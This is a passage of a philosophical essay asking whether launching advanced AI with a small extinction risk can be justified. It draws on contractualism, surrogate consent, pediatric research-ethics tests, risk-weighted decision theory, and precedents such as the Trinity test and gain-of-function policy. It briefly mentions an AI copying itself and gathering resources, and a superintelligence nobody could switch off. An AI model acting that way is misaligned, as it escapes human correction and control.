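A strict contractualist who rejects all such additions seems to take small risks of extinction too lightly. But the existential catastrophes that AI might prevent would also strike everyone together, so this contractualist also discounts the complaints against leaving people exposed to them. The view therefore doesn't automatically favour AI.

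### Who could object to a 2% launch?

In the running example, a launch with a 2% risk makes most living people safer, but not those with less than about 22 years left to live. If only lifetime risk counts, they are the only people who can object to building AI rather than never building it.

The strength of a person's complaint should also depend on how much life they would lose. The table shows this as the change in their expected years of life, leaving out any advances AI might bring to medicine.

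| Who | Risk without AI | Risk with a 2% launch | Change in expected life, 2% launch | Change in expected life, 10% launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with 10 years left | 1.0% | 2.1% | −2 months | −11 months |
| Adult with 40 years left | 3.9% | 2.4% | −1 month | −3.3 years |
| Newborn with 80 years left | 7.7% | 2.8% | +1.2 years | −5.2 years |
| Baby born just after a successful launch, 80 years left | 7.7% | 0.8% | +2.8 years | +2.8 years |

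The adult with 40 years left becomes less likely to die in a catastrophe but still loses about a month of expected life, because a failed launch would take all 40 years, while a plague or war might come near the end of them. By this stricter measure, people need about 45 years left before a launch with a 2% risk benefits them.

One person's complaint against building AI doesn't rule it out, because someone else may have a stronger complaint against not building it. At a launch risk of 2%, building AI would shorten no living person's expected life by more than about three months, but a newborn would lose 1.2 years of expected life if nobody built it. The newborn's complaint is stronger, so a contractualist who compares only these two options should favour building.

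At 10%, by contrast, everyone alive loses, and the newborn loses the most, at 5.2 years. The strongest complaint against not launching comes from people born soon after a successful launch, who would each lose 2.8 years without AI. A contractualist should then oppose the launch even when counting those people in full, because how many of them there are doesn't matter.

However, contractualists have to compare a launch with every available option, not only with never building AI. Suppose that waiting five years would cut the launch risk from 2% to 1%. The lifetime risk would then be about 1.5% for the adult with ten years left, 1.8% for the adult with 40 and 2.2% for the newborn. All three would be safer than with an immediate launch, so each could object to launching immediately, even the newborn, who would still be better off with an immediate launch than with no AI. Only someone who would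 benefit from getting AI sooner, such as a patient hoping for a cure, could object to waiting.

### Can people not yet born complain?

Supporters of AI often appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the distant future. Curran argues that this appeal has little force for anyone who rejects adding up different people's small complaints.

In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund research on AI security. The research would cut the risk that an AI catastrophe kills a nation of 100 million people from ten in ten million to five in ten million, saving 50 lives on average. But each citizen's risk falls by only one in two million, so on the ex ante view each has a very weak claim to Arthur's help. The ex post view doesn't strengthen the case for the research, because in nearly every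 case either everyone in the nation would survive without it or the catastrophe would happen despite it. So Arthur can't justify letting the ten patients die by saying he expected other people to die in their place.

In the example, Arthur is funding safety research, not building AI, and the nation already exists. Curran uses the example to illustrate efforts to help people thousands of years from now. She thinks these people usually have weak claims, however great the dangers they will face, because nobody today can affect their lives with much confidence. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* concludes that, under contractualism, donors should support the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides mosquito nets.

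The same reasoning seems to count against ordinary disaster planning. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran imagines a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. A government can either protect the city or save a single patient, Donald. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives on average, but a contractualist who compares the claims of one person with those of another, one pair at a time, seems required to save Donald.

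Curran offers two replies. First, a government that protects many cities over many years can expect to save somebody eventually, so it can justify the whole programme even if it couldn't justify each project separately. Second, good evacuation plans work reliably when a volcano erupts, so the longer they are in place, the likelier they are to save lives, whereas people's influence on the distant future doesn't become more reliable with time. She admits that a useful programme could conceal a useless project, and that a strict contractualist would still find even a 70% chance of saving lives hard to justify.

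A supporter of AI could compare its protection to an evacuation plan. If a superintelligence reliably stopped plagues, the chance that it had saved people would grow over the centuries. In the running example, a 2% launch would raise humanity's chance of lasting 500 years from 61% to 93%. But this assumes that the protection lasts. If there were only a 5% chance that it did, and it otherwise disappeared at once, the launch would raise humanity's chance of lasting that long by only about half a percentage point. Even if people that far in the future could claim an interest in being born, each would then have only a weak claim to the launch.

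Curran's argument also weakens objections to AI made on behalf of future people. An opponent who cites trillions of future lives is adding up claims, just as a supporter does. Extinction makes the difficulty worse, because people who never exist can't complain. Curran sets this problem aside by assuming that future people's complaints count like anyone else's and, in the chapter with the volcano, that the size of the future population is fixed. Her argument therefore doesn't show what, if anything, would be wrong with ending that population.

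She doesn't think people must accept her result. It seems obvious to her that many small inconveniences can't outweigh a life, and also that people may at least work to prevent catastrophes. She suspects that no moral theory can consistently allow for both.

### What would be wrong with extinction?

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns gives a contractualist answer in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or early death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because the others give no actual person a complaint. On this view, a failed AI launch would wrong the eight billion people it killed but wouldn't wrong anyone else by ending human history.

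But living people may have more at stake in humanity's survival than their own lives. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine living out their normal lives, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks many of the things they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem much less worthwhile. If he is right, even someone with ten years left has a personal reason to care whether humanity lasts another century. A launch with a 2% risk of extinction would raise the chance that it does from 90.5% to 97%, which might outweigh the loss of two months' expected life. A launch with a 10% risk would lower that chance to about 89%, giving that person a further reason to object.

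In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick suggests that humanity is valuable in itself and that people should respond to this value by trying to sustain it. He contrasts this with the view that people should create as many happy lives as possible. Someone who accepts Frick's view can think extinction would be a terrible loss without counting the complaints of people who will never exist. But like Jonas's duty to keep humanity in existence, Frick's view seems to support whichever course makes humanity more likely to survive, with or without AI.

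## Can living people accept the risk on behalf of those who cannot consent?

Bostrom's heart patient can accept the risk of surgery for himself, but many of the more than two billion people under 18 are too young to accept or refuse a risk to their lives. Nobody can ask people who aren't born yet. In medicine, when patients can't decide, a *surrogate* such as a parent or representative decides for them. Perhaps somebody could likewise accept the risk of launching advanced AI on behalf of children and future people.

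### How surrogates decide

A surrogate should follow the patient's known wishes. If an unconscious Jehovah's Witness carries a card refusing blood transfusions, her husband should respect it, even if he thinks a transfusion would be best for her. If nobody knows what a patient wanted, the surrogate should act in her best interests. Parents of small children normally do this, because a two-year-old has no settled views about risk.

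It is hard to follow the wishes of people in the distant future, because nobody knows what they will value. We can safely guess that they won't want to die in a plague. But launching advanced AI trades one danger for another, and we can't infer from that guess which trades they would accept.

The best interests of future people are no easier to judge. Launching AI would change when people meet and have children, so after a few generations it would change who is born. Someone who would never have existed without the launch can hardly be worse off because of it, and someone who is never born because of the launch has no interests to protect. A surrogate must act for a particular person who will exist whichever option she chooses. Children alive today and adults with severe dementia fit that description, and they would also face the launch risk.

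### What researchers may do to children

Rules for medical research on children are the closest worked-out model for this question, because that research also exposes people to danger partly for the benefit of others. Germany's 1931 guidelines prohibited any research that endangered a child. The bioethicist David Wendler argues in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* (2006) that such a ban could severely hinder efforts to find out which medicines are safe and effective for children. Refusing every risk on children's behalf can therefore harm them too.

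American rules are more permissive. Section 46.405 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) covers research that carries more than minimal risk but might directly benefit the child. It sets two main conditions:

- The expected benefit to the children in the study must justify the risk.
- The balance of benefit and risk must be at least as good for them as the available alternatives offer.

Suppose a disease kills 10% of the children who catch it, and a new drug cures it but kills 2% of those who take it. The drug meets the first condition because it kills a smaller share of children than the disease does. It fails the second condition if an older drug also cures the disease and kills only 1%. The researchers also need a parent's permission and the agreement of any child old enough to give it.

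A stricter rule covers procedures that carry more than minimal risk and offer the child no direct benefit. The risk must be no more than slightly above minimal, and the research must be likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's disorder or condition. If a study fits none of the ordinary categories, the US health secretary can still approve it after consulting experts and inviting public comment.

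Many countries define minimal risk in research by comparing it with the risks of daily life. Wendler points out that this could let researchers expose children in a war zone to enormous dangers. South Africa's rules avoid the problem by referring to daily life in a stable society, and Wendler would compare research risks with those that average healthy children face.

### One trial, two tests

A trial usually includes several procedures, some of which help the child while others only produce knowledge. Ernest Prentice, who chaired a committee advising the US health department, gave an example in Relias Media's *Weigh risks/benefits under component analysis model*. Researchers give diabetic children one of two drugs. To measure how the drug moves through the body, they also keep each child in hospital overnight with a tube in a vein and take repeated blood samples.

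Charles Weijer and Paul Miller developed *component analysis*, which requires a separate justification for each risky procedure. In *The ethical analysis of risk in intensive care unit research*, Weijer sets different standards for treatments and for procedures that serve only research. A treatment must be in clinical equipoise, which means that it has enough evidence behind it for informed experts to honestly disagree about which treatment is best. The risk of a research procedure must be as low as sound science allows and reasonable given the knowledge the procedure will produce. If the participants can't consent, that risk must also be at most slightly above the risk of daily life.

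In Prentice's trial, the two drugs are acceptable if experts disagree about which is better. The drugs' benefits can't justify the night in hospital, which has to pass the stricter rule. Prentice thought it could pass, though he expected some committees to disagree.

Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed the *net risks test* instead. Wendler, in *Risk-Benefit Judgments in Clinical Research*, reduces it to three questions:

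1. Does a procedure pose net risks, meaning risks that its benefits to the participant don't outweigh?
2. If so, are those risks low enough, and does the value of the research justify them?
3. Are the net risks of the whole study acceptable when added together?

Each diabetes drug poses no net risk if it is at least as good for the child as the alternatives, including no drug. The blood sampling doesn't benefit the child, so all of its risk is net risk. The committee then decides whether that risk is low enough and whether the knowledge gained justifies it. For this trial, the two tests will probably lead to the same decision.

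Component analysis and Wendler's net-risks test give different results when a treatment is slightly worse than the best one available. Suppose health services want a trial to find out whether an older, cheaper drug that causes a little more nausea works nearly as well as a newer one. If experts agree that the newer drug is better for patients, the trial fails component analysis. Yet the same analysis could allow researchers to put a needle into a participant's spine purely for science. Wendler, discussing a similar example, objects that participants need protection from risk whichever category a procedure belongs to. Under his test, a little extra nausea is a small net risk that valuable research could justify.

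Weijer and Paul Miller replied in *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007) that a rival to component analysis must protect participants, let research proceed, explain how doctors may invite their own patients into trials, deal with studies that mix different procedures, and set consistent standards. They conclude that the net risks test does none of these five things. That seems too harsh, since the test clearly has a way of dealing with mixed studies. Their point about doctors is more serious, because a doctor owes her patient competent care, and it is hard to see how the benefit to other people could justify offering him a treatment she knows is worse.

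*The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment* (Westra and de Beaufort, 2011) recommends using the two tests together. Both tests require researchers to assess each procedure in a trial on children, and US regulators expect this too.

### Can one procedure pay for another?

If researchers add a dangerous and unrelated biopsy to a trial of a drug that may save a child's life, the trial as a whole might still benefit the child. Component analysis forbids using the drug's benefits to justify the biopsy. The net risks test, in its original form, also rules this out because it begins by assessing each procedure separately.

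A later version is less strict. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) describes seven steps that Wendler published with Annette Rid in 2011. In the sixth, the committee asks whether the benefits of other procedures in the study justify the remaining net risks. Wendler's slides suggest why he might allow this. If patients can receive a drug only through a tube into a large vein, everyone weighs the tube's risk against the drug's benefit. He asks whether the same should apply to a liver biopsy that researchers need in order to assess a new treatment for liver cancer. Without the biopsy there would be no trial, and patients would lose their chance of the treatment. He leaves the question open, but the biopsy would at least have to be necessary.

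### Both tests applied to AI

Lawmakers and bioethicists wrote these rules for hospitals, and using them to judge AI goes well beyond anything they proposed.

Under component analysis, a protective AI is like a drug, and its launch is like the tube that delivers it. The treatment must be in equipoise, which for Weijer requires evidence that it might be best. Experts' enormous disagreement about AI risk does not by itself meet this requirement, because experts can also disagree when they have little evidence. The treatment must also be compared with safer tools and a later launch. If nearly all informed experts thought it safer to wait five years, an immediate launch would not be in equipoise, even if they disagreed about whether to launch at all.

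A company might also release a risky model to earn money or to find out how it fails. That release protects nobody directly, so component analysis would limit its risk to slightly more than that of daily life. An American schoolchild has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of dying from any cause in a given year, and a 1% risk of extinction is about 70 times as large. The company could not justify this risk by arguing that children already live with nuclear weapons and the threat of plagues, just as a researcher could not cite a war to justify a dangerous experiment.

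The net risks test compares a launch with each alternative. In the running example, a launch at a 2% risk leaves a newborn safer than never building AI would, so it poses no net risk to her by that comparison. But if waiting five years would cut the launch risk to 1%, launching now poses a net risk of just over half a percentage point. That is nearly 40 times a schoolchild's yearly chance of dying, and far too high to impose on a child for other people's benefit. A launch at a 10% risk poses a net risk to her even compared with never building AI.

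The two conditions in section 46.405 lead to the same result. At 2%, an immediate launch meets the first condition but fails the second if waiting is possible. The second condition closely resembles step 4 of the argument for AI, that no safer route gives as much protection. A guardian who follows these rules therefore can't accept a launch just because it is better than doing nothing.

AI's medical benefits should probably count as well, since a cure would benefit the child directly. It is less clear that wealth should count. Most commentators say that a committee shouldn't count payments to participants as benefits, and by that standard the wealth AI might create wouldn't count either. Wendler finds this odd, because committees do count financial costs as risks. But even if health and wealth both count, a healthy child would still get most of these benefits if AI were launched five years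 later.

The answer also depends on what we compare the child's risk with. Wendler imagines a study that places some families in homes with part of the lead paint removed. Those homes may be safer than the ones the children would otherwise live in, but more dangerous than the ones they ought to have. Under the Moralized Baseline, which uses the second comparison, a developer has to compare AI with a world in which children have the clean air and outbreak monitoring that governments owe them.

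### How cautious should a guardian be?

Two reasonable people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a gamble is worth taking, because one of them is more cautious. The philosopher Lara Buchak represents this attitude with a *risk function*, *r*. Suppose a gamble has a chance *p* of the better of two outcomes. She values it at

worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

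If *r*(*p*) equals *p*, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person's *r*(*p*) is lower than *p*, so the worse outcome counts for more. With several outcomes, she starts with the value of the worst and adds each outcome's gain over the next-worse one, multiplied by *r* of the chance of doing at least that well.

Buchak thinks that anyone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if it is known. Otherwise they should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, so that the person can't fairly complain of recklessness. Mogensen (2024) explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak puts the limit of reasonable caution near *r*(½) = 1/6, which gives the worse half of the possibilities five times as much weight as the better half.

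Such a cautious guardian could still accept a launch, because doing nothing also leaves the newborn at risk of an early death from plague or war. One risk function that fits Buchak's limit is *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.585. Applied to years of life, it makes a launch at a 2% risk worth about 2.9 extra years to the newborn, compared with 1.2 by ordinary expected value, because the guardian also gives more weight to those early deaths. At a 10% risk, the newborn loses the equivalent of about 12 years instead of 5.2. Caution therefore raises the value of a launch if the risk is low enough and lowers it if the risk is high. Waiting five years to cut the risk from 2% to 1% is still the best of these options.

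Caution has more effect on Bostrom's medical argument. Buchak's cautious attitude lowers the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model from about 97% to about 75%. The difference would matter more if a successful launch added only a few years. For a 10% risk to be acceptable, success would have to add about 12½ years to a remaining 40, compared with about 4½ without that caution.

When a decision affects future people, caution about risk can favour extinction over survival. In 2022 the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that anyone deciding for a group should combine its members' attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the most cautious. He then applied this to humanity's survival, which is a gamble because the future could be wonderful or terrible. Suppose, with invented figures, that survival has a 70% chance of being worth +100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100, while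 extinction is worth zero. The expected value of survival is +40, but its value under the cautious risk function is about −20, so someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would have to prefer extinction. Pettigrew doesn't recommend this. He uses it to cast doubt on setting humanity's priorities by combining a theory of value with a theory of choice and accepting whatever they imply.

When judging AI, a cautious guardian of future people has to consider more than the chance of extinction. The outcome she most wants to avoid might be one in which AI prevents extinction but leaves people permanently miserable under a dictatorship.

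Mogensen doubts that respect for other people's attitudes leads to Pettigrew's conclusion, or has much to do with the distant future. He imagines two ways of assigning lottery prizes to two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. Afryea prefers a certain million dollars to an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Beom-seok prefers a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Many people have both preferences. Mogensen arranges the prizes so that one option gives each person the prospect they prefer and the other gives each the prospect they like less, but the pair receives the same total under either option, whichever ticket is drawn.

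Pettigrew's method is based on the total, so the two options come out equally good. But if the aim is to respect what Afryea and Beom-seok think about risk, it would be strange to be indifferent between the options when they both reject one of them. Mogensen concludes that respecting their attitudes requires evaluating each person's prospects separately and only then combining them.

That works only if everyone involved is certain to exist. If a person doesn't exist in some outcomes, she has no level of well-being in them, so nobody can calculate what the gamble is worth to her. Some philosophers give her a level of zero, but Mogensen thinks this makes no more sense than giving logic a temperature. Another solution is to calculate each person's prospects on the assumption that the population she belongs to exists. This can't be right either, because in one example, adding a person with a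 life worth living to one outcome lowers the value of the whole gamble from 6.67 to 4.56, even though nobody else is affected.

Pettigrew replies that only the choice of risk function needs to be justified to other people, since a moral theory may already settle how good the outcomes are. Mogensen answers that anyone who thinks she owes people this justification should also worry about overriding a preference they all share. That seems right. If someone overrode a preference that Afryea and Beom-seok share, it would be little comfort to them that the decision was based on their own attitude to risk.

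If Mogensen is right, Buchak's default can guide choices for today's children but not for people who may never exist. In that case, someone who claims to accept a risk on behalf of people in the distant future is judging which future would be better. That judgment may be a good reason to act, but it isn't consent, and it is no further evidence that AI would lower the total risk.

### Nobody appointed the AI companies

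Even for today's children, AI companies make poor surrogates. Parents who enroll a child in a study are legally responsible for her and usually love her. A research ethics committee checks their decision, and American rules bar members with a conflicting interest from taking part in the review. Nobody has appointed AI companies to look after the world's children, and the companies stand to make a lot of money by going ahead. Their staff would also die in a failed launch, which gives them some reason to be careful, but they have more reason than the children to take the risk because they get a much larger share of the profits.

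One remedy is to separate the people who supply the evidence from those who judge it. Bernabe and colleagues criticise both component analysis and the net risks test for failing to separate these tasks. They think the company that sponsors a trial should analyse the trial's risks, because it has the experts, while the committee should evaluate those risks and make the final decision. By analogy, an AI developer could report what it knows about a system but would have no vote on whether children should bear the risk.

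A launch also differs from a trial in ways that an independent committee couldn't fix. A family can withdraw a child from a trial, and researchers can stop if the first few participants fall ill. *Including Research Subjects without Decision‐Making Capacity Only as Last Resort* explains that Europe's Oviedo Convention permits research on people who can't consent only if equally effective research on people who can consent is impossible. A risk of extinction can't be limited to consenting adults.

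Most adults could at least be asked, but it isn't clear what to do with their answers. Häggström discusses a problem raised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone affected has a veto, one person can stop any project that affects the whole world, including many that almost everybody wants. If they don't have one, Hansson thinks it is misleading to speak of informed consent, because people can't opt out. A veto would also leave others exposed to plagues and wars they never agreed to face.

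Häggström concludes that medical consent is a poor model for such projects, but he doesn't think this allows companies to go ahead without permission. He wants democratic consent, from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That would be far better than a decision by a few executives, but voters in one country can't consent for people in others, and children would still have no vote. Even unanimous consent might not be enough. Segal and Wendler (2024) note in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* that most review committees consider some risks too high even for adults who agree to them.

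### Speaking for people who aren't born

Governments that bury nuclear waste face a similar problem. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette has written about whether living people can give *proxy consent*, or consent on behalf of the future people the waste might endanger. In *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), she argued against permanent burial and favoured storing the waste for about a century where people could monitor and retrieve it. Later generations could then decide for themselves with better knowledge.

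She was not writing about AI, but her proposal suggests that one modest way to act for people whose wishes are unknown is to leave them able to choose. Postponing a launch keeps that choice open, while launching a superintelligence that nobody could switch off would remove it. Waiting also carries risks, since stored waste can leak and a plague can break out before the AI is launched.

Some countries have tried appointing someone to speak for future generations. From 2001 to 2006, Israel's parliament had a commissioner who could comment on bills, but it didn't fill the post again. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but can't overrule them. Such commissioners know no better than anyone else what future people will want, but they don't profit from launching advanced AI.

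The Norwegian philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli has proposed a stronger power. A third of a parliament's members could delay a law until after the next election if they believed it could seriously harm future people. If the same power covered AI launches, it could delay one by four years. In the running example, that delay would add about 0.4 percentage points of background risk, so it would make humanity safer if the extra time lowered the launch risk by more than that.

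## How have earlier risks of this kind been judged?

Governments and scientists have already faced choices similar to whether to launch a superintelligence. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) uses the term *great downside dilemma* for the choice of whether to use a technology that would greatly improve the human condition if it worked but could end civilisation if it failed. Baum compares it to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who was ill and couldn't afford treatment might play.

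In one of Baum's examples, AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. Baum asks whether people should launch it and leaves the question open. If a successful launch removed every other danger, humanity's chance of survival would rise from 40% to 50%, so anyone who accepts netting one risk against the other should say yes. Baum also points out that reducing other risks, such as nuclear war, weakens the case for launching AGI.

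The table compares four earlier cases.

| Case | The risk | The danger to avert | Who decides | Is a lower total risk enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity nuclear test, 1945 | Death of everyone, thought very unlikely | A longer war with Japan | A few officials and scientists, in secret | Not the argument they used |
| Gain-of-function research | A pandemic from a laboratory | A natural pandemic | At first researchers and their funders, later government reviewers too | Not under the US criteria of 2017 |
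| Nuclear deterrence | Nuclear war | Attack or conquest | Nuclear-armed governments | Philosophers disagree |
| Solar geoengineering | Sudden warming if it stops | Severe climate change | No agreed authority | Philosophers disagree |

### A small risk to everyone

Before the first nuclear explosion, some physicists on the American bomb project worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question. The test, called Trinity, went ahead in July 1945 and did not ignite the atmosphere. In their report, dated 1946, the three physicists judged ignition very unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable".

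Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, insisted that ignition had been impossible. Aaronson's 2% is more than 6,000 times Compton's limit.

Trinity does little to support netting. Germany had already surrendered, and the Americans hoped to avoid a bloody invasion of Japan, not to save humanity from extinction. The test is a precedent for a few people accepting a risk on everyone's behalf without asking. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that this needed more research. The Trinity physicists could use known physics to calculate whether a fire in the atmosphere would sustain itself, but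 AI developers have no comparable theory.

### Making viruses more dangerous to prepare for them

The disputed kind of *gain-of-function research* makes pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2012, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka published work on strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human flu. Supporters said the work would help people recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that an accident or theft could start the kind of pandemic the researchers hoped to prevent.

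Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic. American high-security laboratories had recorded four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance that one infection with a transmissible flu would spread around the world. This gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year, with an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. They warned that the estimate might be too high, because some laboratories vaccinate their staff and take extra precautions, or too low, because other countries may have weaker standards.

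Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, replied that his own laboratory was far safer. Its staff were vaccinated, worked with animals in pairs and kept the experiments inside closed cabinets. Starting from the same data, he calculated that such work would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the risk implies one every 10,000 years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million.

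In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If nobody has caught an infection in *n* laboratory-years, the true yearly rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, so 30 clean years are compatible with a risk of 10% a year. By the same rule, if companies had released 60 powerful models without a catastrophe, that record alone would be compatible with a risk of up to 5% per release, and it would be even weaker evidence about a model more powerful than all of them.

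*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including a smallpox outbreak linked to a British laboratory and three outbreaks of SARS. It also reports that by 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu modified to spread between mammals. If each carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, the chance of at least one pandemic over ten years would be between 1.4% and 13%.

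The US government paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for a full risk-benefit analysis of gain-of-function research, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the chance of a pandemic from an accident in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. The paper raises that range to between 0.016% and 0.8% to account for deliberate misuse and research in other countries.

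But Gryphon planned to describe the benefits in words because it didn't have the data to quantify them, so nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits. Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), adds that even complete figures might not settle the matter, because people can disagree about how much weight to give values such as scientific knowledge and security.

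### What the American rules required

In October 2014, after incidents with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu at government laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. According to Lipsitch and Inglesby, the pause potentially affected about 18 NIH projects and did not apply to disease surveillance or vaccine programmes.

The White House science office set terms for ending the pause in OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017). The US health department adopted them in HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), which lists eight criteria. Four of them matter most here:

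- The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
- No feasible, equally effective method would answer the same question with less risk.
- The researchers and their institution have shown that they can work safely and respond quickly to accidents.
- The research is ethically justifiable, in the light of values such as justice and respect for persons.

If a project failed any of the eight criteria, reviewers had to call it "not acceptable" for funding. A favourable balance of risks and benefits was therefore necessary but not sufficient. An experiment expected to save ten lives for every one lost would still fail if a safer experiment could provide the same knowledge.

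Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, base a similar condition on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. Lipsitch and Inglesby would compare a risky experiment with a broader set of alternatives, such as other research or public health work that the same money could fund. They count only the experiment's extra benefit over those alternatives and weigh it against the extra risk.

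The two tests can lead to different conclusions about AI. In the earlier example, the safer tools removed less background risk than superintelligence, so they weren't "equally effective". A superintelligence could therefore pass that criterion if those tools were the only alternative. But it would fail Lipsitch and Inglesby's comparison over the first century, because the tools left less total risk in that period.

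Selgelid rejects pass-or-fail conditions and instead proposes eight considerations that a project can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. They include whether the risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, whether decisions reflect the public's values and attitudes to risk, and whether other countries accept the research. On this approach, an extremely protective AI might be acceptable even if its developer had obtained less public agreement than it should have. Under the 2017 framework, a launch that failed the ethical test would be unacceptable however much protection it offered.

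The framework covered only research that the health department funded, and Congress's auditors at the GAO found that the department did not always share key information about its reviews with the public. The framework also did not create international rules for deciding whether such research should go ahead. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) had noted that no such rules existed, though an escaped virus could spread to any country.

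### The American ban of 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and asked for a new policy. Reason (2025) reported that the White House missed its deadline. The policy was published in July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It forbids federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent body must review borderline projects to make sure they don't fall under the ban.

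In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition. Under a footnote, however, reviewers should still weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. ASPR's official summary of the policy (2026) likewise describes the banned research as posing the highest risks "without commensurate benefits". The government therefore still does some weighing of benefits against risks when it defines what is banned.

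Some microbiologists object that the ban creates risks of its own. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that detects and prevents disease (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the same article. If that research would have saved lives, the pause does harm too, and a badly drafted ban on AI could do similar harm.

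### Threatening war to prevent it

Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent war by threatening to kill enormous numbers of people, most of whom would have no say in starting one. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared it to tying babies to the bumpers of cars. Drivers might then be so careful that nobody died on the roads, but tying the babies to the cars would still be wrong. Michael Walzer replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that people under a nuclear threat, unlike the babies, can live normal lives. He still thought the threat immoral, but he accepted it as a necessity until governments found something better.

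Ramsey's example is a strong objection to the idea that lowering the total risk justifies any means of doing so. It applies less well to AI, because deterrence works only if people are in danger, while AI's benefits don't depend on that.

Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), considered a principle that forbids threatening and endangering large numbers of innocent people. Because it conflicts with a nation's right to defend itself, he narrowed it to forbid only disproportionate threats and risks. He had also proposed that when each option risks a disaster, and people can tell which disaster is likelier but can't give reliable probabilities, they should choose the option that makes disaster less likely. Kavka thought this favoured deterrence, because he judged Soviet domination after one-sided American disarmament to be likelier than nuclear war under deterrence.

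In *Nuclear Disarmament as a Moral Certainty* (1985), Robert Goodin argued that nobody has the evidence to say how likely deterrence is to fail. He therefore preferred one-sided disarmament, because it would make an all-out exchange between two nuclear powers impossible, not just unlikely. The obvious objection is that it would leave the disarmed country open to attack or blackmail.

Neither approach gives a clear answer about AI. Kavka's rule works only if people know which disaster is more likely, and forecasters disagree about that. Goodin looks for an option that makes the catastrophe impossible. Never building advanced AI would make an AI catastrophe impossible, but humanity could still go extinct from other causes.

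Deterrence also leaves people more chances to change course than launching a superintelligence, which might leave them none if it went wrong. If a threat fails to deter an attack, a leader can still decide not to retaliate. Kavka thought a leader might be right to intend a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. Governments can also dismantle their weapons.

### Who let the emergency happen?

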